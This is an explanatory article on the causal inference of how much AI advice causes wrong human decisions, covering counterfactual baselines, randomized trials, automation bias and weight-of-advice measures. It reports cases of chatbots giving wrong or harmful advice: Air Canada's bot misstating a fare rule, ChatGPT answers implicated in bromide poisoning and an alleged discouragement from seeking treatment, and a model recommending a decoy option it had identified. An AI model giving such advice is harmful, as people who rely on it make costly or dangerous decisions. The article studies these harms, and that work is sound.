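# How much did the AI's advice cause? Estimating its contribution to human decisions that go wrong

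## What it means for advice to cause a wrong decision

Advice causes a wrong decision when the person who received it would have decided correctly without it. Some people who decide badly after asking an AI system about travel, medicine, law or money would have decided just as badly without its advice. Distinguishing them from the people whose mistakes the advice caused is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other conditions. Courts and epidemiologists faced the same problem long before chatbots, in disputes over whether a drug or pollutant had made a particular person ill.

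In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. According to another page of the website, they could not claim it after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the difference, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the adjudicator had to decide what Moffatt would have done otherwise. Moffatt said they would not have flown at such short notice had they known they would have to pay full fare. The adjudicator believed this, partly because Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares beforehand and pursued the refund afterwards. Strictly, this compares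 Moffatt's decision with one made knowing the correct rule, which is not quite the same as one made without asking the chatbot. To calculate damages, the adjudicator made a further comparison, with the same flights at the reduced fare, and awarded $650.88.

Often nobody can establish what a person would have decided without the advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man of 60 who came to an emergency department afraid that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide in his food for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. But the plan to remove chloride from his diet was his own, and without ChatGPT he might have dropped it, carried it out harmlessly, or found bromide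 on another website. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes it more likely that he read something similar, but it isn't evidence of what he would have eaten if he hadn't asked.

### Advice, decision and outcome

An AI system gives advice, a person makes a decision, and the decision has consequences. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The physician acts on the prediction or does not, and the patient lives or dies. In the paper's causal diagram, the prediction affects the patient only through what the physician does. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*,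 separate the same steps in a trial at a Wisconsin court, where judges saw a computed bail recommendation in a randomly chosen part of their cases. The arrested person is not supposed to know whether the judge saw one. If the judge mentions it, the recommendation might change the person's behaviour directly, and the experiment no longer isolates the recommendation's effect through the judge's decision.

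Causing a wrong decision is different from causing a bad outcome, because how a decision turns out doesn't always reflect whether it was right. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports a suit by Scott Winters, a former pastor, who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) nearly killed him. Even if Winters would have gone to a doctor without the chatbot's advice, the doctor might not have found the clot in time to change the outcome.

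Correct advice can also cause an error, because a person can misread it, or distrust it and do the opposite. Zhang, Skalnes and their co-authors assume that a correct prediction never leaves a patient worse off than an incorrect one, but concede that the assumption may fail if physicians act against predictions. They also propose a test that compares outcomes among patients for whom one tested model was right and another wrong. The assumption is false if these patients did better on average with the model that was wrong about them, but it may still be false for some of them even if they did not.

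### Two decisions for every case

Statisticians express "what would have happened otherwise" with potential outcomes, which here are two decisions for each case. The aided decision is the one the person makes with the AI's advice available. The unaided decision is the one the same person would have made in the same case without it. Let *A* be 1 if the aided decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define *U* likewise for the unaided decision. The effect of the advice on that case is *A* − *U*, which is 1 if the advice caused an error, −1 if it prevented one, and 0 if it made no difference to whether the decision was right.

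Only one of the two decisions takes place. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both responses of the same unit, so the effect on that unit cannot be observed. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can claim to have seen both responses of the room only by assuming that the room's response does not change over time and that the first flick does not affect the response to the second.

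People cannot unread advice, so once they have seen it, an experimenter can no longer observe what they would have decided without it. Asking for a decision first and showing the advice afterwards comes closer to comparing the same person's decisions with and without advice. But a person who has already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from someone who sees it before deciding.

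Crossing the two decisions gives four kinds of case:

| | Unaided decision right | Unaided decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aided decision right** | Right both ways | Advice-prevented error |
| **Aided decision wrong** | Advice-caused error | Error that would have happened anyway |

The advice affects whether the decision is correct only in the top right and bottom left cells. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) calls these counterfactual hits and counterfactual misses.

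A case in the bottom left cell can also have other causes. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, imagine Ted, who has smoked for 20 years, lives beside a busy road and develops lung cancer. It can be true both that he would have avoided cancer without the smoking and that he would have avoided it without the traffic fumes. They therefore prefer "a cause" to "the cause", and point out that the probabilities of several such causes can add up to more than 1. Similarly, the man with bromide poisoning would presumably have stayed well if he had never decided to give up chloride, and that remains true even if ChatGPT's answer was also necessary for his illness.

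### One hundred cases

Suppose 100 people each face one case. Without the AI, 30 of them would decide wrongly, and with it 28 would. On average the advice did a little good, since it lowered the error rate by two percentage points. But those figures could have come about in at least two quite different ways.

| | Many errors moved | Few errors moved |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 58 | 70 |
| Advice-caused errors | 12 | 0 |
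| Advice-prevented errors | 14 | 2 |
| Errors that would have happened anyway | 16 | 28 |
| Wrong unaided decisions | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong aided decisions | 28 | 28 |
| Share of aided errors that advice caused | 43% | 0% |

Let *c* be the number of errors the advice caused, *p* the number it prevented, and *b* the number of people who are wrong both with and without it. With the advice, *c* + *b* = 28 people are wrong, and without it, *p* + *b* = 30 are. Subtracting gives *p* − *c* = 2, so the advice prevented two more errors than it caused. The totals don't determine *c* or *p* individually, and *c* can be any whole number from 0 to 28. If *c* is 28, then *b* is 0, so the advice caused every error people made with it and prevented all 30 they would have made without it.

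These histories would call for different responses. In the left-hand column, 12 people were right before they saw the AI's advice and wrong afterwards, so they can fairly complain. An engineer who found out what misled them could remove up to 12 errors. In the right-hand column, the advice misled no one, and the 28 remaining errors come from people it failed to help.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of the users click a button under the old design and half under the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Kallus concludes that a zero average effect does not show that a change is harmless, and proves that even with an unlimited number of users, such a test generally cannot determine the share of people harmed. The only exceptions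 are degenerate cases in which, among people who are alike in everything on record, either everyone with the change or everyone without it has the same result. Recorded differences between people narrow the range of possible answers, but seldom to a single number.

### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Whether advice makes people err more or less often is a different question from whether it produced a particular error. The first is about the effects of causes, or what follows from an intervention. The second is about the causes of effects, or whether an earlier event brought about something that has already happened. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, trace this distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and complain that statisticians still seldom draw it. Gelman (2010), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, calls the two kinds forward and reverse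 causal questions. He thinks reverse questions are often more interesting and motivate much of social science, but that forward questions are easier to answer.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas illustrate the difference between the effects of causes and the causes of effects with Ann, who has a headache. In a large randomized trial, 30% of people like her recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is still deciding whether to take aspirin, she can compare these rates and decide to take it. The rates are all she needs, because she is uncertain only about a future event and the trial gives its probability under each choice. Now suppose she took the aspirin and her headache went away. She knows both events happened but not whether one caused the other. No one in the trial showed this relation, because each participant either took aspirin or went without it, so no one's outcome was observed both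 ways. Dawid and Musio argue from this that potential outcomes are unnecessary for the effects of causes, where two forecasts are enough, but unavoidable for the causes of effects.

Forecasts of that kind still need a fair comparison, which records of ordinary use rarely provide. Dawid and Musio give the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. That treatment will look worse even if the two are equally good, a distortion known as confounding. Advice can be confounded in the same way. For example, in the right-hand column above, the AI causes no errors. Imagine that 40 of those 100 cases are hard and 60 are easy, and that without advice people get 25 of the hard cases and 5 of the easy ones wrong. Advice reduces the errors on hard cases to 23 and leaves the errors on easy cases at 5. If people consult the AI only on hard cases, the records will show errors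 in 23 of 40 decisions with advice (58%) and 5 of 60 without it (8%). The AI will appear to be very harmful, even though it prevented two errors and caused none.

Random assignment removes this distortion. When a coin flip decides who gets the AI, assignment doesn't depend on how hard a case is, how able the person is, or which of the four cells the case belongs to, so each group is a fair sample of all the cases. The error rate in the group with the AI estimates what the rate would be if everyone had it, and the rate in the other group estimates what it would be if no one did. As Holland shows, the difference between these rates estimates the average of *A* − *U*, even though nobody has observed *A* − *U* for any single case. If the coin flip decides only who may use the AI, the difference estimates the effect of access, and the average includes people who had the AI but never asked it anything.

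Suppose an experimenter takes 10,000 cases in the proportions of the example and flips a coin for each to decide whether the person gets the AI's advice. Each group would have about 5,000 cases, with roughly 1,500 errors without the AI and 1,400 with it, so the experimenter could report the two-point improvement with some confidence. If the left-hand column is true, about 600 of the 1,400 people who erred with the AI would have been right on their own, and 800 would have erred anyway. If the right-hand column is true, all 1,400 would have erred anyway. The experimenter's counts are the same either way, so they can't show whether the AI caused a particular error. That depends on what the same person would have decided without the AI, and randomization makes the groups comparable but still shows only one decision per case.

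An experimenter could infer individual effects from the average by making an assumption. The simplest one Holland considers is a constant effect, meaning that the treatment changes every unit's response by the same amount, so the average holds for each individual. This assumption suits some continuous measurements. For decisions that are either right or wrong, a constant effect would have to be 1, 0 or −1 in every case, and an average of −0.02 rules out all three. Some people gained from the advice and others did not, and the experiment does not identify which. The share of aided errors that would not have occurred without the advice is called the probability of necessity. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) notes that without stringent assumptions, even a randomized experiment yields only upper and lower limits for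 it.

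## Compared with what? Choosing the alternative to the AI's advice

What a person would have decided "without the AI" depends on what they would have used instead. Someone who can't ask a chatbot about a rash might guess, search the web, phone a pharmacist or do nothing, and each option carries a different chance of a wrong decision. In the example of the 100 cases, 28 people erred with the AI and 30 without it. Suppose the 30 errors came from guessing, and only 25 people would have erred with a search engine. The AI then prevented two more errors than it caused compared with guessing, but caused three more than it prevented compared with searching.

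The choice of alternative also affects how to classify a single error. Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's wrong advice about her rash. She would have guessed wrong by herself, but would have found the right answer on a health service's website. Her error is advice-caused if the alternative is the website, but would have happened anyway if the alternative is guessing. If she sues, the relevant alternative is whichever of the two she would actually have done. For a hospital considering replacing its telephone advice line with a chatbot, the alternative is the telephone line, because the hospital can decide what callers get instead of the chatbot.

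### No help at all

Comparing advice with no help shows how much the advice adds to what people can work out alone. Psychologists who study judgement usually want to know this, and so would a charity planning to offer a chatbot to people who have nobody else to ask.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, ran experiments of this kind for *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT analysed the answers of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to scenarios that tend to provoke known errors of reasoning. It randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had no language model, the second could choose to open one, the third had to send the model at least one message before answering, and the fourth had to do the same with a model instructed to prompt reflection and not to give answers.

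In one scenario, a volunteer has booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the local library offers a better room for free. The volunteer can't recover the money, so the hotel is the wrong choice whatever it cost. People without a model were 29 percentage points more likely to choose the hotel if they had read that the volunteer had paid the full £300 fee rather than only a £30 deposit. Among people who had to consult the ordinary model, the gap was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport and gets stuck behind a truck. This bad luck made people without a model 32 points more likely to choose the less reliable route next time, compared with 10 points for those who had to consult the model.

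Requiring people to use a model reduced the influence of a random number on their estimates more than giving them the option did. Participants said whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it. The true figure is about 9,900. Without a model, seeing the higher number instead of the lower one raised the median estimate by about 24,000. The increase was about 10,000 among people who could click to open the model and about 2,000 among those who had to use it.

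The AI's advice made one bias, the decoy effect, worse. When BIT added a pointless third option to a choice between a cheap and an expensive magazine subscription, the share choosing the cheap one fell by 10 percentage points among people without a model and by about 30 among people who had to consult one. In BIT's own tests, the model could identify the third option as a decoy and still recommend the subscription it was meant to promote.

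These estimates are less secure than the randomization suggests, because many people left before the end. The share who finished was 94% without a model, 83% with the optional one, 70% with the compulsory one and 65% with the reflective one. People who stayed differed from those who left in age, employment and income. BIT calculated how far the results could move if the missing participants had been as unusual as possible, and found that some effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Online experimenters also can't fully enforce "no help". Some participants may have had a search engine open in another tab, and reported use of outside help differed between the groups more than any other characteristic BIT compared.

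### The person's usual sources

Most people who lose access to a chatbot still have other sources of help. A health ministry that wants to know whether chatbots make the public's decisions better or worse than they are now should compare chatbots with whatever people already use. This comparison also comes closest to the unaided decision, because each person in the control group chooses their own substitute.

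Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used it in a trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

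Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high for the controls, who used their usual sources, such as a search engine or a familiar website, so the chatbots left people worse off at this task. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, with no statistically significant difference from the controls. A lawyer who saw only the chatbot users' records would find wrong decisions in more than half the cases and might blame the chatbots, even though the controls did about as badly.

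A company could get a much more flattering result by testing the models without users. Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. These figures show what would happen if the model read a complete description and made the decision itself. In real conversations, users left out symptoms and often didn't include a relevant condition in their answer even when a model had mentioned it.

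The trial's results may not fully apply to today's chatbots and their users. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. They also required people in the chatbot groups to send at least one message per scenario, so the results show the effect of having to consult a chatbot rather than of having access to one.

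A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared a chatbot with both a search engine and no help. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four topics, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics show what happens without help.

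Research increased belief in true statements relative to false ones, with an estimated effect of 0.26 in the study's statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The estimated difference between chatbot and search engine was only 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots therefore inform voters when compared with no research, but make no detectable difference to what voters learn when compared with search. The title's "as effectively as" is a little too strong, because only effects within 0.05 of zero had been defined in advance as negligible, and the interval leaves room for a small advantage for either. Chatbot users finished sooner, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

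It also matters whether the AI replaces people's usual sources or is added to them. Bean and colleagues gave people a chatbot in place of what they would normally use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that tested the addition of AI. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases with their conventional digital resources, and a random half also had GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). A hospital considering a GPT-4 subscription would want this comparison, because its doctors would keep their other resources.

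### A human adviser

A clinic that might replace a nurse with a chatbot needs to compare the two directly. Similarly, if a person says they would have called a solicitor had the chatbot not seemed so helpful, it is relevant to compare the chatbot with a solicitor.

The result will depend heavily on which human the experimenter compares the AI with. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 new university students spend two weeks interacting with a chatbot or a human peer, or writing brief journal entries (abstract in beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The peer reduced loneliness more than the chatbot did (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). In another trial, students in psychological distress used a conversational AI platform or attended group therapy for 12 weeks, and a third group was on a waiting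 list. Anxiety was lower in the AI group than in the therapy group (ReachMD, *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial*, 2026).

The trials didn't measure decisions, so they are useful here mainly for their design. Each included a third group with little or no help, so its researchers could find that an AI is worse than a person but still better than nothing. Replacing a person with an AI changes both the advice and its source. Researchers can separate the two effects by labeling identical advice as coming from a person.

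### Correct advice from the same AI

The adjudicator in Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada compared Moffatt's decision with the one he would have made if the chatbot had given him the correct fare rule. Engineers make the same comparison when they ask how many bad decisions fixing a fault would prevent.

Such a correct answer is often a realistic alternative. Two of Bean and colleagues' participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

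Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured how much specialists' ratings depend on whether the advice they get is correct. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

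| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

It is tempting to read the last row as showing that wrong advice cost very experienced radiologists 36.8 points compared with working alone. But the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, and the study had no unaided arm. Let *R* be the share they rate correctly with right suggestions, *W* the share with wrong ones, and *N* the share they would rate correctly with none. Then

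*R* − *W* = (*R* − *N*) + (*N* − *W*).

The gap is the benefit of right suggestions plus the harm of wrong ones, and Dratsch and colleagues measured only the total. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly by themselves, the whole gap is harm. If they would have rated 45.5% correctly, the whole gap is the benefit of right suggestions, and wrong ones did no net harm. If they would have rated 70% correctly (*N* = 70%), the benefit is 12.3 points and the harm 24.5. The equation also assumes that the mammograms with right and wrong suggestions were equally difficult. Each radiologist saw right and wrong suggestions on different images, so a difference in difficulty would change the gap too.

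Researchers who include unaided readings can estimate *N* − *W* directly. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers handled false alarms better and kept good specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly clear). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. These numbers are small and come from a different task, but they show that wrong advice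 can greatly harm some readers' accuracy and do no net harm to others', which *R* − *W* alone can't show.

An experiment with all three conditions can measure the benefit and the harm separately. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes one in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, later with AI suggestions, and finally with both suggestions and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

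### An AI that does not answer

A developer deciding whether a chatbot should refuse medical questions needs to know what people would do after a refusal. So does a regulator considering a ban on some kinds of advice. Being refused differs from having no AI, because the person has already spent time asking and may take the refusal as a sign that the matter is serious.

BIT's reflective model withheld answers and asked questions back, which is close to a refusal. In the version of the hotel scenario with the £30 deposit, about 23% of people without a model made the wrong choice. BIT's regression estimates imply about 16% with the model that gave answers and 30% with the reflective model. So the answering model reduced errors by roughly 6 points compared with no AI, and by 13 compared with the reflective model. In the version with the full fee, the reflective model made almost no difference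 to the number of wrong choices. The dropout problem applies here too, although the two compulsory models took about equally long to use and lost similar shares of participants.

A model that withholds its answer can still influence people. BIT also asked people whether it is morally acceptable to kill one person to save five, first by switching a train to another track and then by pushing a man off a bridge. People who used the reflective model answered the two questions more consistently than people without a model. An experimenter who used the reflective model as the control would therefore miss any influence it shared with the answering model.

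*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial that assigned 2,302 people in Britain to nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, with different instructions to the model about safety, how practical the advice should be, and whether to use the participant's personal details. The ninth, a control group, discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the first eight groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

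GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice to follow, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, so the 16-point difference is between advice on a personal problem and advice on a hobby. The 75.6% doesn't show how many people acted because of the advice, since someone advised to exercise more might have done so anyway. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

Well-being was slightly lower immediately after personal advice than after a chat about hobbies, and at follow-up the two were indistinguishable. This suggests discussing a problem with GPT-4o was no better for people than discussing a hobby with it. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

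In each group, about 6 to 8% of participants got measurably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Without the hobby group as a control, someone could easily have attributed the cases in the personal-advice group to the advice, but the comparison shows no sign that the advice raised the rate.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | How much does the advice add to what people can do alone? | BIT's group without a language model |
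| Usual sources | Do people decide better or worse than they do now? | Bean and colleagues' control group |
| A human adviser | What would change if an AI took over a person's role? | The peer in the loneliness trial that UBC News reports |
| Correct advice from the same AI | How much difference does a mistake in the advice make? | Right and wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment |
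| An AI that does not answer | Should the AI answer questions of this kind? | BIT's reflective model |
| A different conversation with the AI | What does advice on a problem add to a chat? | The hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial of personal advice |

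## Measuring how far advice moves a judgment

In what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, an experimenter asks someone (the "judge") for a decision, shows them advice and then asks again. If the first answer is the decision the judge would have made without advice, the researcher can count the errors that the advice caused and those it prevented. But the first answer can differ from that unaided decision in several ways, and most of these experiments report how much the advice influenced the judge rather than whether the judge's answers were wrong.

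### Two estimates and a ratio

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant estimates some quantity without help, sees an estimate from an adviser (a person, a group or an algorithm), and then gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. In a typical example from *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024), students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, saw someone else's guess for each and answered again. They could earn a bonus of up to about $4.50 for accuracy.

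The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. Suppose a buyer first thinks a second-hand bicycle is worth £100, a chatbot estimates £160, and the buyer settles on £130. The weight is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5.

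If the bicycle is really worth £90, the advice increased the buyer's error from £10 to £40. If it is worth £150, the advice reduced the error from £50 to £20. The weight is 0.5 either way, because the formula doesn't include the true value. Moving from £100 to £130 makes the estimate worse if the true value is below the midpoint, £115, and better if it is above.

### How much weight people give to advice

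*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way to the advice (95% interval 37% to 42%). They moved 32% of the way when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, although few of the participants were children or over 65.

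Bailey and colleagues report that how good advice seemed predicted how much weight people gave it, but its actual accuracy did not. If so, a wrong answer from an AI with a good reputation could move people further than a right answer from one with a poor reputation. The evidence about accuracy is thin, though. Bailey and colleagues could code it for only 35% of the effect sizes and left it out of the analysis that compared the predictors with each other. In a separate analysis, accuracy did predict the weight people gave advice.

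The 39% may be slightly too high. A test for publication bias suggested that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises the average.

Psychologists often conclude from such figures that people take too little advice, because averaging two independent and equally accurate estimates usually reduces error, which makes the right weight 0.5. But the right weight is 0.8 if the advice is the average of four people's estimates, each as good as the participant's own, and it may be 0 if the advice is badly wrong. So an average weight of 0.39 can be too low for good advice and too high for bad advice in the same experiment.

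People sometimes give advice more weight than their own opinion, particularly when the question matters to them. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television show whose contestants guess, for example, how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and can win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). Each of the 49 contestants could ask for advice three times, from relatives or friends, celebrities, or viewers in their home town. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.58. Yet their estimates were hardly more accurate after the advice than before it, and always averaging their first estimate with the advice would barely have helped. The contestants chose when to ask and may have done so when they were least sure, which would help explain the high weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik also mention an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues in which family doctors estimated the probability of cancer from realistic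 descriptions of patients, and gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54.

### One average, different numbers of errors

An average weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that a typical person moves 39% of the way. Suppose 100 buyers each value the bicycle at £100 at first, see the chatbot's estimate of £160, and then pay their final valuation. Paying more than £140 would be a mistake, so all 100 would have decided correctly without the advice.

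| How the buyers respond | Average weight | Buyers who overpay |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 move 39% of the way, to about £123 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 40 ignore the advice, 42 go halfway and 18 adopt it | 0.39 | 18 |
| 61 ignore the advice and 39 adopt it | 0.39 | 39 |

The same average weight is compatible with no advice-caused errors or with 39 of them.

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, propose a model that separates these responses. In the first stage a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. Only those who compromise reach the second stage, where they decide how far to move. If *a* is the share of people who adopt the advice, *c* the share who compromise and *m* the average weight among those who compromise, then

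average weight = *a* + *c* × *m*.

For the middle row of the table, this is 0.18 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.39. Himmelstein and Budescu call this approach a dual hurdle model. Researchers can use it to test whether a feature of the advice changes how many people use the advice or how far the compromisers move. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed three sets of experiments, including Logg and colleagues' comparison of algorithmic and human advice. In each set, the weights peaked at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between.

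The largest application of the model is a 2026 meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, in which Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and relatively few people adopted the advice outright. But studies and participants varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. A company that knows only the average weight its users give to a chatbot's estimates therefore can't work out how many of them adopted a wrong figure outright.

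Many decisions also have no middle option. Someone with chest pain may become a little more or less worried after reading a chatbot's answer, but still either goes to hospital or stays at home.

### Is the first estimate the unaided decision?

A first estimate in an experiment may be a quick guess that the person might have revised before deciding, even without an AI. Suppose the bicycle buyer would have raised the estimate from £100 to £115 after thinking a little longer. The advice then accounts for only £15 of the £30 rise, and its weight, measured from £115, is 15/45, or 0.33.

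Experimenters can check whether reconsidering alone changes people's estimates by asking a control group to estimate twice without advice. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports such an experiment, in which 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. In the main part of the experiment, the control group's first estimates were wrong by 70% on average and their second by 71%. Reconsidering didn't make them more accurate as a group, although some individuals may have improved while others got worse.

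Second thoughts can be more useful if something prompts people to question their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people to assume that their first answer was wrong and then answer again, and found that averaging the two conflicting estimates can improve accuracy. Outside the laboratory, people may also have days to reconsider, and can search the web or ask a friend, so the first estimate is a poor guide to what they would have decided without the advice.

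Participants in these experiments usually know that they will receive advice and can then change their answer, so some may put less effort into their first estimate. Their first estimates would then be worse than the decisions they would have made without advice, and comparing first and final estimates would overstate how much the advice helped. Rebholz and Hütter (2022) also found that when the same participants sometimes expected advice and sometimes did not, they gave less weight to the advice they had not expected.

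Having to state an answer first can change the aided decision too. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining other people's estimates. They had the same information about past accuracy in both tasks. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* reports three studies in which people used others' opinions to estimate the calories in foods. People who suspended their own judgment until they had seen those opinions favoured their own views less and were more accurate.

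Many people ask a chatbot before they have settled on an answer. They have no stated estimate to defend, so the advice may well influence them more than it would in a judge-advisor experiment. Such an experiment could therefore underestimate how many errors wrong advice causes in ordinary use.

### Learning from earlier advice

Most judge-advisor experiments ask each participant many questions of the same kind. Participants may learn from the advice on the first few, so their first estimates on later questions may no longer be unaided.

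Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt set out to measure this. Students in their study estimated 10 distances without advice and then another 20. For these 20, one group received a previous participant's estimate before giving their final answer, and the control group did not. The table shows both groups' average errors after the advice began, as a percentage of the true distance.

| | First estimate | Final estimate |
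|---|---|---|
| With advice | 47% | 43% |
| Without advice | 70% | 71% |

Comparing the first and final estimates in the top row suggests that advice reduced the error by about 5 percentage points (before rounding), while comparing the two groups' final estimates suggests 28 points. The second figure is larger because the advice had already improved the first estimates. Students who guessed much too high or too low had probably learned from it what a plausible distance is. Schultze and colleagues attribute 83% of the total benefit in this experiment to such learning. When they repeated the comparison with other tasks and advisers, the share ranged from 76% to 94% for advice of at least medium quality.

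Bad advice might also make later first estimates worse, in which case an experimenter would miss much of the harm. In another of the experiments, students guessed the weights of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella. One group received advice from the least accurate of 61 earlier participants, whose estimates were wrong by 523% on average. This group's first estimates were wrong by 235%, compared with 199% in the group without advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 33 students in each group and errors that varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The advised students also knew that their adviser had ranked last.

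Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly choosing some people to receive no advice at any point. Earlier advice then can't affect those people's answers, but the researchers learn only group averages.

### When the advice is close to the first estimate

The ratio can take extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the bicycle buyer's first estimate is £100 and the chatbot's is £102, a buyer who reconsiders and settles on £110 has a weight of 5, and one who settles on £95 has a weight of −2.5. If the chatbot also says £100, the formula divides by zero. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but even a few extreme values can distort an average.

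Rebholz (2023) gets round this by estimating the weight *w* from many trials together, using the equation

final = *w* × advice + (1 − *w*) × first + random error.

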